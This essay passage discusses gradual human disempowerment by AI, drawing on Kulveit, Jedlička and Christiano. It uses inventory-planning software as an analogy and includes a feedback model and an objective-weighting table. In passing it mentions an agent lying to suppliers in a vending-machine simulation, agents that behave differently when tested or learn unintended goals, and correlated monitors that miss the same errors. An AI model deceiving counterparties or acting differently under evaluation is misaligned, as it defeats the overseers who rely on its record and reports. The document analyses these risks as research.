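Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, imagines that everyone has an AI adviser that represents their interests. Companies and states would have them too, and could afford much stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today may still outwit its better lawyers, because they are human, but a cheap assistant would probably lose to the company's most expensive model. Millions of individuals' assistants would also have to agree on what to do, while a company's assistants would already share the same aims.

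Kulveit still expects personal representatives to help, but thinks people also need a state that works to keep its citizens powerful. It is unclear how much an advantage in computing power helps in a negotiation. Kulveit's group tried to study this by having AI systems bargain with each other, but had to cut nearly all of the work for lack of money.

### Resistance and delay

A gradual loss of control leaves time to react, and people rarely lose influence without complaint. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also produce protest movements, new laws and open conflict, any of which could slow or reverse the process.

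A simple model shows how much this matters. Let k be the further loss of influence that follows from each point already lost. If k is below 1, a direct loss of 5 points grows to a total of

5 ÷ (1 − k) points.

With k = 0.9, people lose 50 points. If each point lost also alarms people enough to win back 0.4 of a point, k falls to 0.5 and they lose only 10 in total. If k is 1 or more, people keep losing points until they have none left. Nobody has measured k, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that it is high, and Jedlička thinks they have left out the resistance that would lower it.

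Christiano expects resistance, but fears that it will be badly aimed and that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Fixing small failures promptly could even be a disadvantage, because people might then never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to act. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, people have less to lose, but also less to rely on for putting things right.

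### Where planning software is a poor analogy

Planning software pursues a fixed objective in a narrow task. Alibaba's program can learn a foolish way to balance stock against empty shelves, but it can't negotiate with a supplier or hire someone. A general AI agent may find ways to reach its target that its owner never considered, such as lying to suppliers, as one model did in the vending-machine simulation. It could also learn a goal other than the one its developers intended, and the difference might not show until the agent had more freedom to act.

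Firms can also judge planning software by comparison. Amazon replayed the previous year's orders, Zalando blocked overrides for some products but not others, and any retailer can look at its rivals' results. Nobody can run a second economy without AI to see which one serves people better. Comparing countries that automate at different speeds would give some indication, but those countries trade with each other and copy each other's technology.

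Unlike a replenishment program, a more capable agent might behave differently when tested, if it could tell a test from real work and had something to gain. Amazon came to trust its ordering software through a long record of good behavior, but in that case such a record would be weaker evidence that the agent could be trusted. Christiano worries that giving more influence to systems that seem trustworthy also rewards systems for seeming trustworthy.

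Errors could also spread further. A fault in one retailer's forecasting program usually affects only that retailer, but thousands of firms may build their agents on the same few language models. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when similar agents fail together, the result can look like agreement. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same errors, 10% get past both, so the second check makes people more confident without catching any more errors.

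Agents may also act faster than anyone can review them. A planner usually has some hours to object to a supermarket's order. Two firms' agents could negotiate a contract in seconds, and a firm that waited for a person's approval might lose the deal. That speed is closer to the automated trading in Knight Capital's 45-minute failure than to a supermarket's weekly ordering.

In other respects, planning software may make the future look worse than it will be. Planners can't ask an MRP program about its plan, but they can ask a language model about a decision, and the answers may help them find a mistake. People also have little reason to care whether a person or a machine orders toothpaste, so their willingness to leave that decision to a machine is weak evidence that they would give up control of their livelihoods or their government as easily.

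### Changing an order and changing the goal

A person who overrides an order rejects one result of the software's calculation. Someone who changes the objective alters what the software is trying to achieve, and so may change every order. The table takes the two orders from the earlier Alibaba example, where turnover time had half weight in the program's penalty, and adds the penalty with full weight:

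| Order | Days out of stock | Turnover time | Penalty with half weight on turnover | Penalty with full weight on turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 5% | 20 days | 15 | 25 |
| 260 units | 2% | 24 days | 14 | 26 |

With half weight, the program selects the larger order. If a manager doubles the weight, the program selects the smaller one and also shifts toward smaller orders for thousands of other products. A company's override rate could therefore fall to zero while its managers kept full control of the objective. Conversely, planners could change a third of all orders in a company where nobody could change the objective.

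The two kinds of control are less independent than this suggests, because overrides can show managers what the objective leaves out. Supermarket managers who moved orders to quieter days were allowing for the cost of shelving goods, which the software left out. Zara's managers wanted to clear their stock, while the software was maximizing revenue. If planners stop looking at individual orders, senior managers may still have the right to change the objective but know much less about when to do so.

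Setting the software's objective gives managers control only if three conditions hold. The software has to pursue that objective, which is straightforward for a formula with two terms but much less certain for a general agent. Managers have to find out whether the result is what they wanted, and Christiano expects this to become harder as measures drift away from what people care about. The firm also has to be able to compete while pursuing a different goal. If its board accepts lower profits to reduce risks to the public and its competitors don't, the firm may shrink until its choice hardly matters.

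*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar distinction for society, between challenging decisions, revising objectives, and revising the arrangements that govern what AI does. An economy's objective emerges from what millions of firms pursue under the laws and competition they face, not from a board's decision, so people who wanted to change it would have to change those laws. Skill at correcting purchase orders would give them no special advantage in doing that.
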